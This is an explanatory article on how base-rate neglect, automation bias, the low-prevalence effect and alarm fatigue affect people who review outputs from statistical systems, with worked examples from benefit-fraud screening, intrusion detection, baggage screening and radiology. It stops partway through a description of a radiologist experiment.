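# How Judgment Biases Affect Human Oversight of Statistical Systems

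## Base rates, common errors and the jobs people do around a statistical system

A statistical system is a program or fixed rule that turns data about a case into a prediction, a score, an alarm or a recommendation. Radiology departments use such systems to find disease on X-rays, courts to estimate whether a defendant will miss a hearing, and welfare agencies to flag claims that may be fraudulent. People remain involved at nearly every step. Engineers choose the data and set the threshold for an alarm, and staff answer the alarms. Laws or internal rules often also name an overseer, whose job is to check, correct or stop the system's outputs.

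An overseer has to judge how likely the system is to be right about the case at hand. Psychologists have studied such judgments for more than half a century and found regular errors in them. The best known is a tendency to give too little weight to how rare the thing in question is. The harm an error does depends on the overseer's job, since the same mistake may lead one person to do an hour of needless checking and another to refuse an honest claim.

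### Bayes' rule by counting

Take a welfare agency that receives 10,000 benefit claims, of which 1% are fraudulent. This 1% is the base rate, the share of all cases in which the thing looked for is present, before anyone knows anything about the particular case. A program screens the claims and flags 90% of the fraudulent ones and 5% of the honest ones. The 90% is the program's sensitivity and the 5% is its false positive rate. Counting the claims gives:

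| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The program raises 585 flags and 90 of them are right, which is 15%. This share is the positive predictive value, and it is the number a caseworker with a flagged claim needs. It is low because there are 99 honest claims for every fraudulent one, so the small fraction of honest claims flagged by mistake still outnumbers the fraudulent claims the program catches.

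Bayes' rule is the same division with rates in place of counts:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The rule can also be written in odds, which makes people's errors easier to measure. Before the program runs, the odds of fraud (the probability of fraud divided by the probability of honesty) are 1 to 99. A flag is 18 times as likely on a fraudulent claim as on an honest one (90% divided by 5%). This figure is the likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence. Multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio gives 18 to 99, which is again a probability of 15%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, so the log odds of fraud (the logarithm of the odds) after a flag equal the log odds from the base rate plus the logarithm of the likelihood ratio.

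A caseworker who ignores the base rate will put the chance of fraud far above 15%. She may read the sensitivity as the answer and say 90%. *Two base rates, two weights* (Shavit, 2026) traces this confusion, the inverse fallacy, to the choice of divisor. Sensitivity is the 90 true flags divided by the 100 fraudulent claims, while the positive predictive value is the same 90 divided by the 585 flagged claims. She may instead assume that fraud and honesty are equally likely before the flag, in which case the flag raises the odds of fraud to 18 to 1, or 95%.

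To decide what to do with a flag that is right 15% of the time, the caseworker also has to weigh the harm from each kind of mistake. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard rule in its model of radiologists, which is to act when the odds that the condition is present exceed the harm from a false positive divided by the harm from a false negative. The odds that a flagged claim is fraudulent are about 0.18, so opening an enquiry is worthwhile if a needless enquiry does less than 18% of the harm of a missed fraud, which may well be true. Stopping the payment at once does much more harm when the claimant is honest, and the same 15% may not justify it. A caseworker who looks into every flag is therefore not necessarily misjudging the probability of fraud.

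### Base-rate neglect and the dispute over it

Base-rate neglect means giving the base rate too little weight when judging how likely something is in a particular case. In a classic 1978 demonstration, Casscells and colleagues asked physicians, house officers and students about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test with a false positive rate of 5%. They had to estimate the chance that someone with a positive result has the disease, knowing nothing about the person's symptoms. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* (Johnson and Tubau, 2015) reports that 18% gave the right answer of 2%, while 45% answered 95%. The question leaves out the test's sensitivity, but this hardly matters, because even a test that catches every case yields about 50 false positives for each true one.

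Manrai, Bhatia and colleagues asked a new group of 61 physicians, house officers and students the same question in 2014. Only 14 got it right, and 95% was again the most common answer. *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*, in Science News, reported that 6 of 25 attending physicians and 2 of 10 medical students answered correctly. The exact percentages are unreliable because these were small groups of whoever was available and the repeat took place in a single hospital, but the size of the typical mistake is harder to dismiss.

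A question with one right answer shows that people err without showing what they did with the numbers. For that, economists use an equation that David Grether introduced in 1980. It puts a free weight on each part of the sum above:

log odds after the evidence = α × log(likelihood ratio) + β × log odds from the base rate

Bayes' rule is the case in which both weights equal 1. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) explains what other values mean. A person with an α below 1 reacts too little to the evidence, and one with an α above 1 reacts too much. A β below 1 indicates base-rate neglect, and a β above 1 indicates that the person relies too much on the base rate. Researchers ask people for probabilities across many problems, convert the answers to log odds, and estimate the weights by regression.

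Estimates of the weight people give the base rate tend to fall between total neglect and full use. In an experiment with abstract problems, *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation* (2024) found an average weight of 0.45, and only 12% of individual predictions matched Bayes' rule. *Belief Bias Identification* (2024) estimates the weight at 0.68. For a flagged benefit claim with a true probability of 15%, a person who weighs the evidence correctly would judge the probability to be 44% with a base-rate weight (β) of 0.68, and 70% with a β of 0.45. Partial neglect still causes a large error when the event is rare, because the log odds that the person is shrinking are large in magnitude.

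An answer can also be too high for reasons other than β. The weight on the evidence in *Belief Bias Identification* was 2.2, more than double what it should be. With both of that experiment's weights, the judgment in the fraud example is 96%, slightly worse than the answer of someone who ignores the base rate but weighs the evidence correctly. A person may also use the base rate correctly but have the wrong figure for it. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* reports that 414 family physicians were asked for the chance, before any test, that a patient had breast cancer. Their median answer was 10%, while the evidence pointed to 0.2%. A caseworker who believed that 10% of claims were fraudulent would, with flawless reasoning, conclude that a flag is right two times in three. She would need a correct figure for the base rate, because practice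 in probability would not fix her error.

Some psychologists think base rate neglect has been overstated. Koehler (1996) reviewed the literature in *The Base Rate Fallacy Reconsidered* and concluded that people almost always use base rates, to a degree that depends on the structure of the task and how they picture it, and that they use them more when they have learned them implicitly. Koehler also objected to the standard used to judge people's answers, because few real tasks fit the simple textbook set-up unambiguously. In the fraud example, the 1% base rate holds for all claims, but a caseworker may deal only with self-employed claimants, or only with claims that a colleague has already found odd, so it is not obvious which base rate she should use.

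Gigerenzer (1991) went further in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, arguing that most of the so-called errors, including base-rate neglect, do not violate probability theory. In his view, researchers had overlooked the difference between the probability of a single case and a relative frequency, and the errors shrink or vanish when the wording of the question reflects it. One study supported this, with 72% of answers correct when the medical question was put in counts of people. Kahneman and Tversky, who had made base-rate neglect famous in the 1970s, replied in *On the reality of cognitive illusions* that judgments of frequency also show large and systematic biases.

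Much of this disagreement is about the word "neglect". Daniel Benjamin's 2019 survey of the experiments finds that people on average underweight base rates but don't ignore them, which is compatible with both Koehler's "almost always used" and Kahneman and Tversky's "too little". Nobody has a good account of when people will give base rates more or less weight. Johnson and Tubau note that the typical mistake changes with the format of the question, and that some people answer with the base rate alone, the reverse of neglect. Bordalo and colleagues, in *How People Use Statistics*, find the same instability across versions of one problem and see no unifying explanation so far. Weights estimated from word problems are therefore a poor guide to how a particular caseworker will judge real claims. The experiments still give good reason to check how she uses base rates, especially if she receives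 many flags and seldom hears how the cases turned out, because she then has little chance to learn the base rate from experience.

### Errors in using a program's output

Agarwal and colleagues adapt Grether's equation to a person who has her own information and also sees a program's output. The equation puts one weight on the program's output and another on the log odds she would reach without it. Automation bias means giving the output too much weight relative to one's own information, and automation neglect means giving it too little. Because both errors depend on the relative weights, someone who halves both weights draws conclusions that are too timid but shows neither error.

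A different mistake is to treat a system's output and one's own impression as separate evidence when both rest on the same data. Agarwal and colleagues call this signal dependence neglect. Suppose the program flags a claim mainly because the address does not match an official register. The caseworker opens the file, notices the address, and feels that her suspicion confirms the flag. If the address is the only evidence, the probability is still 15%, but if she counts the flag and her impression as independent evidence of equal strength, she multiplies the odds by 18 twice and reaches 77%.

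The low-prevalence effect is the tendency of searchers to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. It is an error in searching rather than calculating. When real cases are rare, an overseer may therefore believe too many of the system's flags and also miss the few real cases it fails to flag.

In *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues (2025) propose modelling over-reliance on a system as base-rate neglect. They treat the system's suggestion as the evidence in Bayes' rule, with its sensitivity and false positive rate, and what the user knows from elsewhere as the base rate. A user who relies on the suggestion alone ignores the base rate, and in their account this happens in many instances of over-reliance. The paper is conceptual. It describes a prototype interface that would calculate the probability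 for the user, but it reports no experiment.

Base-rate neglect explains overreliance well when a program only flags a rare event. A caseworker who takes a flag as 90% proof of fraud trusts the program too much because she ignores how rare fraud is. But many programs give a probability instead of a flag, and a well-calibrated probability already includes the base rate, so a caseworker who neglects it relies on the program too little. If a program puts a claim's chance of fraud at 2%, and she then finds a document that is five times as likely in a fraudulent claim as in an honest one, she should conclude that the chance is about 9%. If she ignores the 2% and goes only by the document, she gets 83%.

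People can also over-rely on a program without neglecting a base rate. Suppose an employer phones to report that the wages on an unflagged claim are false, and the caseworker approves the claim anyway because the program raised no flag. Fraud is rare, so the base rate also favored approval. Her mistake was to ignore specific evidence that the program never had. One could count the phone call as part of the "base rate", and the prototype comes close to this when it has users enter their own estimate before it displays the advice. But the term would then cover everything the user knows, and the proposal would be true by definition.

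Experimenters can measure base-rate neglect and over-reliance separately. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) had 46 people sort fictitious patients into colds, influenza and dengue fever with a program's advice. They inferred base-rate neglect from how often participants named each disease. They counted over-reliance when a participant gave up a correct first answer for the program's wrong one, and had a separate category for participants who kept a wrong answer when the program was right. Agarwal and colleagues found automation neglect among professional radiologists, which is evidence against a general rule that people who err with probabilities defer to machines. Base-rate neglect is one cause of over-reliance, probably an important one where events are rare and the system gives only a bare alarm, but it can also cause under-reliance.

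### Six jobs

"Human oversight" covers several kinds of work, and one person may do more than one of them. In the benefits agency they look like this:

| Job | What the person does | An error to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Chooses the training data and the threshold at which the program flags a claim | Tuning the program as if fraud were commoner than it is |
| Alarm responder | Receives the flags and decides how to react to each | Base-rate neglect |
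| Advised decision-maker | Decides every claim with the program's output in view | Automation bias, automation neglect, signal dependence neglect |
| Reviewer who may overrule | Looks at an output that stands unless she replaces it | Objecting to correct outputs |
| Decision-maker for assigned cases | Decides the claims that a rule sends to her, while the program settles the others | Applying the base rate of all claims to a selected pile |
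| Auditor of samples | Checks a random sample of finished claims to estimate how often the program errs | Drawing too few claims to find rare errors |

The advised decision-maker and the reviewer may look at the same screen, but the advised decision-maker makes the decision, using the system's output as one input among others. The reviewer starts from a decision the system has already made and has to find a reason to change it. Overruling means replacing a system's output with a different decision in a particular case.

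Delegation means assigning each case in advance to the program alone, to a person alone, or to a person who sees the program's output. Agarwal and colleagues make the assignment depend on the program's prediction, so that a claim might go to a caseworker only when the program is unsure. This changes the base rate among the claims the caseworker sees. Of flagged claims, 15 in 100 are fraudulent, compared with about 1 in 1,000 unflagged claims, so a caseworker who assumes the agency-wide rate of 1% for either group will misjudge it.

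Auditors do not change individual decisions, so they cannot make one worse, but they can misjudge the system if their sample is too small. The program misses 10 frauds among 9,415 unflagged claims. An auditor who checks 100 of those claims at random has about a 90% chance of finding no missed fraud, and might then wrongly report that the program misses none. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, she would have to check about 2,400.

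### The arithmetic of overruling

Two rates determine whether the power to overrule a statistical system is purely a safeguard, and people tend to think about only one of them.

Suppose a program decides 1,000 yes-or-no cases and gets 20 wrong. A reviewer checks every case, catches 80% of the errors, and wrongly overrules 10% of the correct outputs. Because each case has only two possible answers, overruling a wrong output always corrects it. The reviewer therefore corrects 16 errors but introduces 98 new ones among the 980 correct outputs. With the 4 errors he missed, the total is 102, about five times as many as there would have been without review.

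The general condition takes one line. Write *e* for the program's error rate, *s* for the share of errors that the reviewer spots and *w* for the share of correct outputs to which he wrongly objects. Per case he mends *e* × *s* errors and makes (1 − *e*) × *w* new ones, so overruling reduces the number of errors only if

*s* ÷ *w* > (1 − *e*) ÷ *e*

With an error rate of 2%, the program produces 49 correct outputs for every wrong one. The reviewer spots 80% of the errors and objects to 10% of the correct outputs, so he is only 8 times as likely to object to a wrong output as to a correct one, and he spoils more cases than he fixes. To break even while still spotting 80% of the errors, he would have to object to no more than 1.6% of the correct outputs. He could object only when he is sure, but he would then miss more errors. If he spotted half of the errors and objected to 1% of the correct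 outputs, he would fix 10 cases in every 1,000 and spoil about 10. At his current accuracy, he would improve the results of a program that erred in more than one case in nine.

Bayes' rule applies here too, because the reviewer's objection is itself an alarm about a rare event, a program error. Only 16 of his 114 objections, or 14%, are right. When all errors are equally harmful, overruling helps only if more than half of the objections are right. Base-rate neglect does harm here because it can push the reviewer's confidence past that threshold. Suppose something in a file strikes him as wrong, and that impression is 8 times as likely when the program has erred as when it has not. He should be 14% sure that he has found a mistake, and let the output stand. If he ignores how seldom the program errs, he will be 89% sure. If he gives the base rate a weight of 0.45, like the average participant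 in *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation*, he will be 58% sure and will still overrule.

Errors seldom cost the same, of course. Let *M* be the cost of an error that the reviewer mends and *N* the cost of an error that he introduces. He then saves *e* × *s* × *M* per case and adds (1 − *e*) × *w* × *N*, and overruling pays only if

*s* ÷ *w* > ((1 − *e*) ÷ *e*) × (*N* ÷ *M*)

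The reviewer who corrected 16 errors and introduced 98 is worth having if each corrected error would have done more than about six times as much harm as each new one. This can happen when, for instance, the program's mistakes put people in danger and the reviewer's only cause delay. The formula leaves out the cost of the reviewer's time, so the actual threshold is higher.

Which outputs a person reviews also matters a great deal. A reviewer at the benefits agency with the same two rates would correct 80% of the program's errors and wrongly overturn 10% of its correct decisions. On 10,000 claims, the program alone makes 495 false flags and misses 10 frauds, for a total of 505 errors. If she reviews every claim, the total rises to about 1,050. If she reviews only the 585 flagged claims, she clears 396 honest claimants and wrongly clears 9 fraudulent ones, and the total falls to 118. She is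 equally accurate in both arrangements, but the program is wrong about 85% of the claims it flags and only 0.1% of those it doesn't. Reviewing the flagged claims would be worse than no review only if one missed fraud did more harm than 44 false accusations.

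## People who answer alarms about rare events

Reviewing only the flagged cases works well as long as a fair share of the flags are right, which is hard to achieve when the event is very rare. An intrusion detection system, for example, reads a network's activity logs and raises an alarm when something looks like an attack. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson calculated how accurate such a system would have to be for a fair share of its alarms to be right.

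### How few false alarms a network can afford

Axelsson imagined a small site with a few dozen workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. Its computers write about 1,000,000 log entries a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in about 10 entries. He took the number of entries from an earlier study of intruders' traces, but estimated the number of intrusions himself because real figures were hard to get. If ten entries count as one event, the site has 100,000 events a day and 2 of them are intrusions, a base rate of 0.002%.

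| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Real alarms, if the system catches every intrusion | Real alarms, if it catches 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% |

A detector with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 correctly ignores 99.9% of harmless events, yet only about one in 50 of its alarms is real. For most alarms to be real, the false positive rate has to be lower than the base rate, which is 1 in 50,000 here, and lower still if the detector misses some intrusions. Catching more intrusions helps much less than lowering the false positive rate. In the bottom row, raising sensitivity from 70% to 100% only increases the share of real alarms from 58% to 67%. Several detectors in the test results Axelsson collected had false positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, though the best came close to what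 he required.

Axelsson's requirement also rests on a guess about how many false alarms people will tolerate. He assumed that one security officer with other duties could put up with about half of the alarms being false. He knew of no experiments on security staff, and studies of control rooms in power stations and factories suggested that most operators would have lost faith in a device by that point. A hundred alarms a day might be few enough to check, but he expected nobody to care about them if only 2% were real. He also repeated advice from 1948 that burglars should break in during working hours, when the staff are used to false alarms.

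Real networks now produce far more alarms than Axelsson's imaginary one. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements by Yang and colleagues at a security operations centre, the office where analysts watch an organisation's alerts. The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% were true attacks, or about 2 to 13 a day. At one minute per alert, checking even 24,000 would take 50 analysts a full eight-hour shift.

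Many of these alerts were not ordinary mistakes. About 27% concerned attacks that had failed, and in another 49% the rule correctly matched an activity that turned out to have a business reason. A more accurate detector would not remove that 49%, because the activity did fit the rule and the program had no information about the reason for it. Staff who maintain the rules can write exceptions for such activity, but *The Exclusion Ratchet* finds that exceptions accumulate and persist. An attacker whose behaviour fits an old exception would not trigger that rule.

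Developers can also underestimate how many false alarms a system will raise when the event it detects is rare. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a program for spotting malicious commands that produced far more false positives than its developers expected. They later traced their surprise to the base-rate fallacy. They decided against making the program much stricter, since it would then miss more attacks, and preferred to have analysts check the extra alarms. That choice is reasonable only if the analysts keep checking carefully when nearly everything they look at is harmless.

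### A second check on a flagged claim

Analysts who investigate an alarm add a second piece of evidence to it. In the benefits agency, the program's flag is right 15% of the time. Suppose a caseworker then makes an independent check, such as a call to the employer, that is right nine times in ten for fraudulent and honest claims alike. Among the 585 flagged claims, the check indicates fraud in 81 of the 90 fraudulent ones and about 50 of the 495 honest ones. A flagged claim that also fails the check therefore has a 62% probability of being fraudulent.

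The base rate for this second judgment is the 15%. A caseworker who ignores it will reason that because the check is right nine times in ten, a claim that fails it is 90% likely to be fraudulent. She would expect about 13 of the 131 people she accuses to be honest, but about 50 are. Under the rule that compares odds with harms, the correct odds of about 1.6 to 1 justify stopping a payment if a wrongful stop does less than 1.6 times the harm of a missed fraud. Because she believes the odds are 9 to 1, she would stop payments even where a wrongful stop does eight times the harm. The check is much more reliable when it clears people, since only 9 of the 450 or so flagged claims that pass it are fraudulent.

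All of this depends on the check being independent. If the caseworker only looks again at the address that set off the flag, the probability of fraud stays at 15%. More often, the check relies on some of the same evidence as the program. Suppose it still catches 90% of the frauds but wrongly points to fraud in half of the honest claims that the program flagged, because the same bad records mislead both. It then points to fraud in 81 fraudulent claims and about 248 honest ones, so the probability rises only to 25%. The agency could easily overlook this. If the check does slightly better than usual on unflagged claims, it will still correctly clear 90% of honest claims overall, and any test on ordinary claims will confirm that figure.

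### Searchers who have learned that targets are rare

The caseworker who says 90% is too ready to believe that a case is fraudulent, but people who spend hours looking for something rare tend to be too reluctant to believe they have found it.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures of other objects on a noisy background. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They also answered that no tool was there much more quickly when tools were rarer. In 2007 Wolfe's group repeated the experiment with X-ray images of luggage, and the share of threats missed rose from 20% when half of the bags contained one to 46% when one in fifty did.

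These volunteers had nothing at stake and little practice, but the effect also appears in newly trained professionals. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, gave 125 new screeners five blocks of baggage images and found that they missed more threats when threats were rare. Training had not removed the effect, though the screeners were still at the start of their careers.

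Real threats are often rarer than anything in these laboratory studies. For *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), Mitroff and Biggs used records from a mobile phone game in which players inspect luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Detection fell roughly with the logarithm of an item's frequency. Security analysts may perform differently from game players, but true attacks among Yang's alerts are at least ten times rarer than an item that appears 0.15% of the time.

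When targets are rare, searchers may miss more of them either because they are worse at telling targets from harmless items or because they demand more evidence before reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, separated these explanations in a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition in which 1–30% of trials had a target with one in which 40–60% did. Rarity raised the threshold for saying "target" by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift, but had no reliable effect on the ability to tell targets from harmless items. The true shift is probably smaller, because larger studies found smaller effects, which is a sign of publication bias, and more than half of the eligible comparisons were left out for lack of reported data.

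Searchers have another threshold, for when to give up looking, and it may also fall when targets are rare. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays. Their results suggest a further cause, since people missed the rare targets mainly while their minds were wandering. These explanations are compatible, because people who expect to find nothing have less reason to pay attention, but the causes need different remedies.

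Bayes' rule justifies some of this shift. When the share of bags with a threat falls from 50% to 1%, the odds that a bag contains one, before the screener looks at it, fall by a factor of 99. A screener who thought a missed threat and a needless bag search equally bad should then want 99 times stronger evidence before raising the alarm, and would miss more threats as a result. But the screener's employer would accept a great many needless searches to find one bomb, and searchers don't seem able to set their thresholds to match just by knowing this.

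### Operators who stop responding

People who answer alarms don't have to search for problems themselves, but they learn from experience that there is seldom anything to find. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* reports that devices in adult intensive care sound about 820 alarms per patient per day, and that more than 80% need no action. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* found that nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before receiving a guide to handling them and 46.9% after. In the remaining cases, they silenced the alarm without looking into it, reacted late or did nothing.

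Those percentages don't measure how often patients came to harm, and silencing a monitor that has beeped all day over a loose sensor may be right. But nurses who silence alarms by habit will eventually silence one that matters. In interviews for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, a nurse described a colleague who had her back to a patient when the patient's blood pressure suddenly dropped. Someone had silenced the alarm, and nobody noticed in time. The patient survived but did not recover well. *CORTEX* (2025) cites a similar failure in computer security, the theft of data from the American retailer Target. Security software had raised alerts, but staff missed them among many unimportant ones.

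Busy nurses differ from idle ones in many ways, so experiments give better evidence that false alarms themselves reduce responses. In a driving simulator study, *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, drivers who had received a false warning of an approaching emergency vehicle were slower to move over for a real one. One false warning had about the same effect as two. But in the 2026 experiments of *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, drivers ignored warnings that included false alarms whether or not the system was fairly reliable. The same paper lists simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often at different false alarm rates. False alarms can clearly reduce responses, but nobody can yet give a rate at which people will stop answering.

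People who set alarm thresholds often make the problem worse in trying to prevent harm. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes the usual approach in safety work, which is to set the threshold very low so that the system misses as few dangerous events as possible. This makes the system more sensitive, but the system and the person together may catch fewer of these events than before. If a system flags 99% of dangerous events and staff respond properly to 40% of its alarms, whether real or false, they deal with about 40% of the events. If a higher threshold means the system flags only 80% but staff respond properly to 90% of its alarms, they deal with 72%.

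### Base rates told and base rates experienced

People thus give the base rate too little weight when they state probabilities in word problems, but in long searches it strongly affects how much evidence they want before acting. The difference probably comes mostly from how they learn the base rate. The physicians who said that a positive test meant a 95% chance of disease had read the figure of 1 in 1,000 once, in a sentence, while Wolfe's volunteers saw the base rate reflected in one display after another. This fits Koehler's observation that people use base rates more when they have learned them implicitly.

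Reminders do little to counter the low prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. In Scientific American's interview *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe said that people have little voluntary control over the effect and can't overcome it by telling themselves that the rare target is important. Radiology Tree's *Can radiologists learn from airport baggage screening* quotes a 2010 psychophysics paper that calls stricter instructions "probably futile". However, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) found that motivated searchers were less affected.

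The effect of rarity seems to depend partly on feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in threshold, by about one standard deviation, in experiments that told people after every trial whether they were right. When targets are rare, such feedback mostly confirms that "nothing there" was correct. Without feedback, the threshold can even shift the other way. In one experiment described in *When experience does not promote expertise*, people sorted coloured dots, and as blue dots became rare they began to call purplish dots blue. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, contrasts this widening of a rare category with the usual effect in visual search. Rarity therefore does not lower everyone's readiness to act, and the effect seems strongest when people keep learning that nothing was there, as an analyst does from nearly every alarm she investigates.

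No single experiment establishes this reconciliation. The word problems measure the probabilities people state, while the search tasks measure whether people press a button, and the two usually involve different groups of people. If the reconciliation is right, a caseworker might believe nearly every flag in her first month and hardly look at them after two years. Telling her that fraud is rare would help at first, but later she would need help to keep checking the flags.

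### Inserting known targets

If people respond poorly to rare events because they seldom encounter them, one remedy is to add simulated ones. Many countries require airports to use Threat Image Projection, which adds a fake weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. Screeners who spot it learn at once that it was a test, and supervisors use the results to see who needs more training.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether inserted targets also make people better at finding real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among slightly crooked Ls. Only 10% of the 250 ordinary displays contained a T. When the researchers added 50 displays with known targets and gave feedback after each, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with no measurable rise in false alarms. Scattering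 the added displays through the session worked about as well as showing a burst of displays in the middle, half of which contained a T.

The second experiment is more worrying for security work. The researchers had 160 students look for both a T and an O, and varied which letter they inserted. Students got better at finding the inserted letter but no better at finding a letter that was never inserted. Eye tracking in a third experiment explained this pattern. Insertions raised the share of targets students found from 68.0% to 75.6%, but students looked at about the same number of items before giving up. They looked sooner at items that resembled the inserted targets. An agency that inserts known types of fraud should therefore expect little improvement in detecting a new type. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* likewise concluded that adding unimportant targets is a poor way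 to keep people from missing important ones.

Real threats are harder to imitate than the students' task was. CREST's *What improves people's ability to detect rare targets*, a guide for security practitioners, warns that projected images may not yet look real enough to change screeners' sense of how common threats are. In a breast screening simulation, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did no better than having two people look at every image.

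Inserting staged attacks need not take much of analysts' time. In a stream where 1 alert in 10,000 is a true attack, adding about 100 staged attacks per 10,000 alerts would raise the share of alerts that are real or staged attacks to 1%, for 1% more work. Raising it to 10%, the rate in Becker's ordinary displays, would take about 1,100. Nobody has shown that either figure would keep analysts alert. Staged attacks also let a manager estimate how often an analyst misses attacks, because the manager knows the right answers. If an analyst misses 30 of 100 staged attacks, her true miss rate for attacks of that kind is probably between about 21% and 39%, a far better estimate than the organisation could get by waiting for real attacks.

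Bursts of frequent targets with feedback have the longest record of success. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies in 2007, including slower responses and searching in pairs, and only the bursts raised detection of rare targets. They also raised false alarms. In 2013, new airport screeners also found more rare threats after a burst. Bursts suit work in which nobody can give accurate feedback on ordinary cases. *When experience does not promote expertise* notes that identity checks would not need a human screener if someone already knew whether each decision was right. A false alarm at the airport leads to a bag search, which most people would consider acceptable. In a benefits office, it may leave a family unable to pay its rent, and the agency would have to decide whether more detections justify that harm.

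### Ranking alarms and showing their probabilities

Unlike inserted targets, which change how common targets seem, ranking and filtering change how common they are among the cases a person sees. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and Ozawa, 2026) reviews 119 publications on software that filters, ranks, groups or summarizes alerts for analysts. *CORTEX* presents a system in which several language model agents divide up an investigation and look up evidence. It also describes older systems that close harmless alerts automatically after learning from analysts' past decisions.

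Filtering can cut the number of alerts to a manageable level, but most of those left may still be false. Suppose a day brings 24,000 alerts, of which an average of 2.4 are true attacks. A filter that closes 99% of the harmless alerts and wrongly closes 10% of the attacks leaves analysts about 242 alerts. Fewer than 1% of these are real, so analysts will still spend nearly all their time on harmless activity. No one reviews the attacks that the filter closes. A filter trained on analysts' past decisions may also repeat their mistakes, since a real attack that a tired analyst closed will be labeled harmless in the training data.

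Ranking also fails when attackers know how to look ordinary. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) notes that common ranking tools rely on statistics such as an event's rarity. Some attackers use only the legitimate commands already installed on a machine, so their actions can rank near the bottom of the list. An analyst working from the top down would reach those actions last, when she has good reason to expect no attack.

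Showing the probability that an alarm is real directly addresses base-rate neglect, because the person no longer has to calculate it. For airport systems that detect explosives automatically, CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021) reports that screeners' willingness to follow an alarm depends on how likely it is to be real, and recommends clear instructions where that chance is below 50%. An accurate display of "2%" could therefore make people respond less, even when a 2% chance is enough to justify a check. The display would help more if it also showed what to do at that probability, which the organisation can work out in advance from the harms involved. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes something similar for security analysts, with confidence signals adjusted to how harmful each kind of mistake is. Its evidence so far comes from simulations, and it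 leaves a planned test with 25 students and 15 practitioners for future work.

Aids that mark possible targets also need testing with people. In the 2025 study *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, participants searched for undersea threats with and without a program that marked likely ones. Before they got tired, they mistook about 82% of harmless objects for threats with the program and 80% without it, so the program did not reduce false alarms.

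## Radiologists who see a program's probabilities

A person who sees a program's probability instead of just an alarm still has to combine it with what she knows herself. Radiologists do this when they read an X-ray alongside a program's predictions. Agarwal and colleagues tested how well radiologists do it in an unusually large experiment, and estimated how much automation neglect and signal dependence neglect they show.

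### The experiment

The 227 participants were professional radiologists. Most worked for companies that read X-rays remotely for American hospitals, and 33 worked for a Vietnamese hospital group. The radiologists diagnosed cases drawn from a set of 324 records of past patients at Stanford University's hospitals.

Participants always saw the chest X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the program's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, which can resolve ambiguities in the image. For example, a cloudy patch on a lung probably comes from pneumonia if the patient has a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely if there is no cough. The program, a 2019 neural network called CheXpert, had no access to the history. It was trained on 224,316 X-rays and gave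 a probability for each finding on a list.

For each finding, the radiologist set a slider to the probability that it was present and said whether she would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results concern two broad findings, airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (something unusual about the heart or the space around it). Most chest findings have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest specialists to read every case with its clinical history. The researchers counted a finding as present if the specialists' average probability was above 50%, and it was about 15% of the time. Accuracy in this experiment means agreement with the five specialists.

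The researchers used three designs, because each has a weakness that another avoids:

| Design | Radiologists | What each radiologist did | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | Read 60 patients once, 15 in each condition | Nobody reads the same patient with and without the program |
| 2 | 33 | Read 60 patients four times, once in each condition, at least two weeks apart | Radiologists may remember a patient or an earlier prediction |
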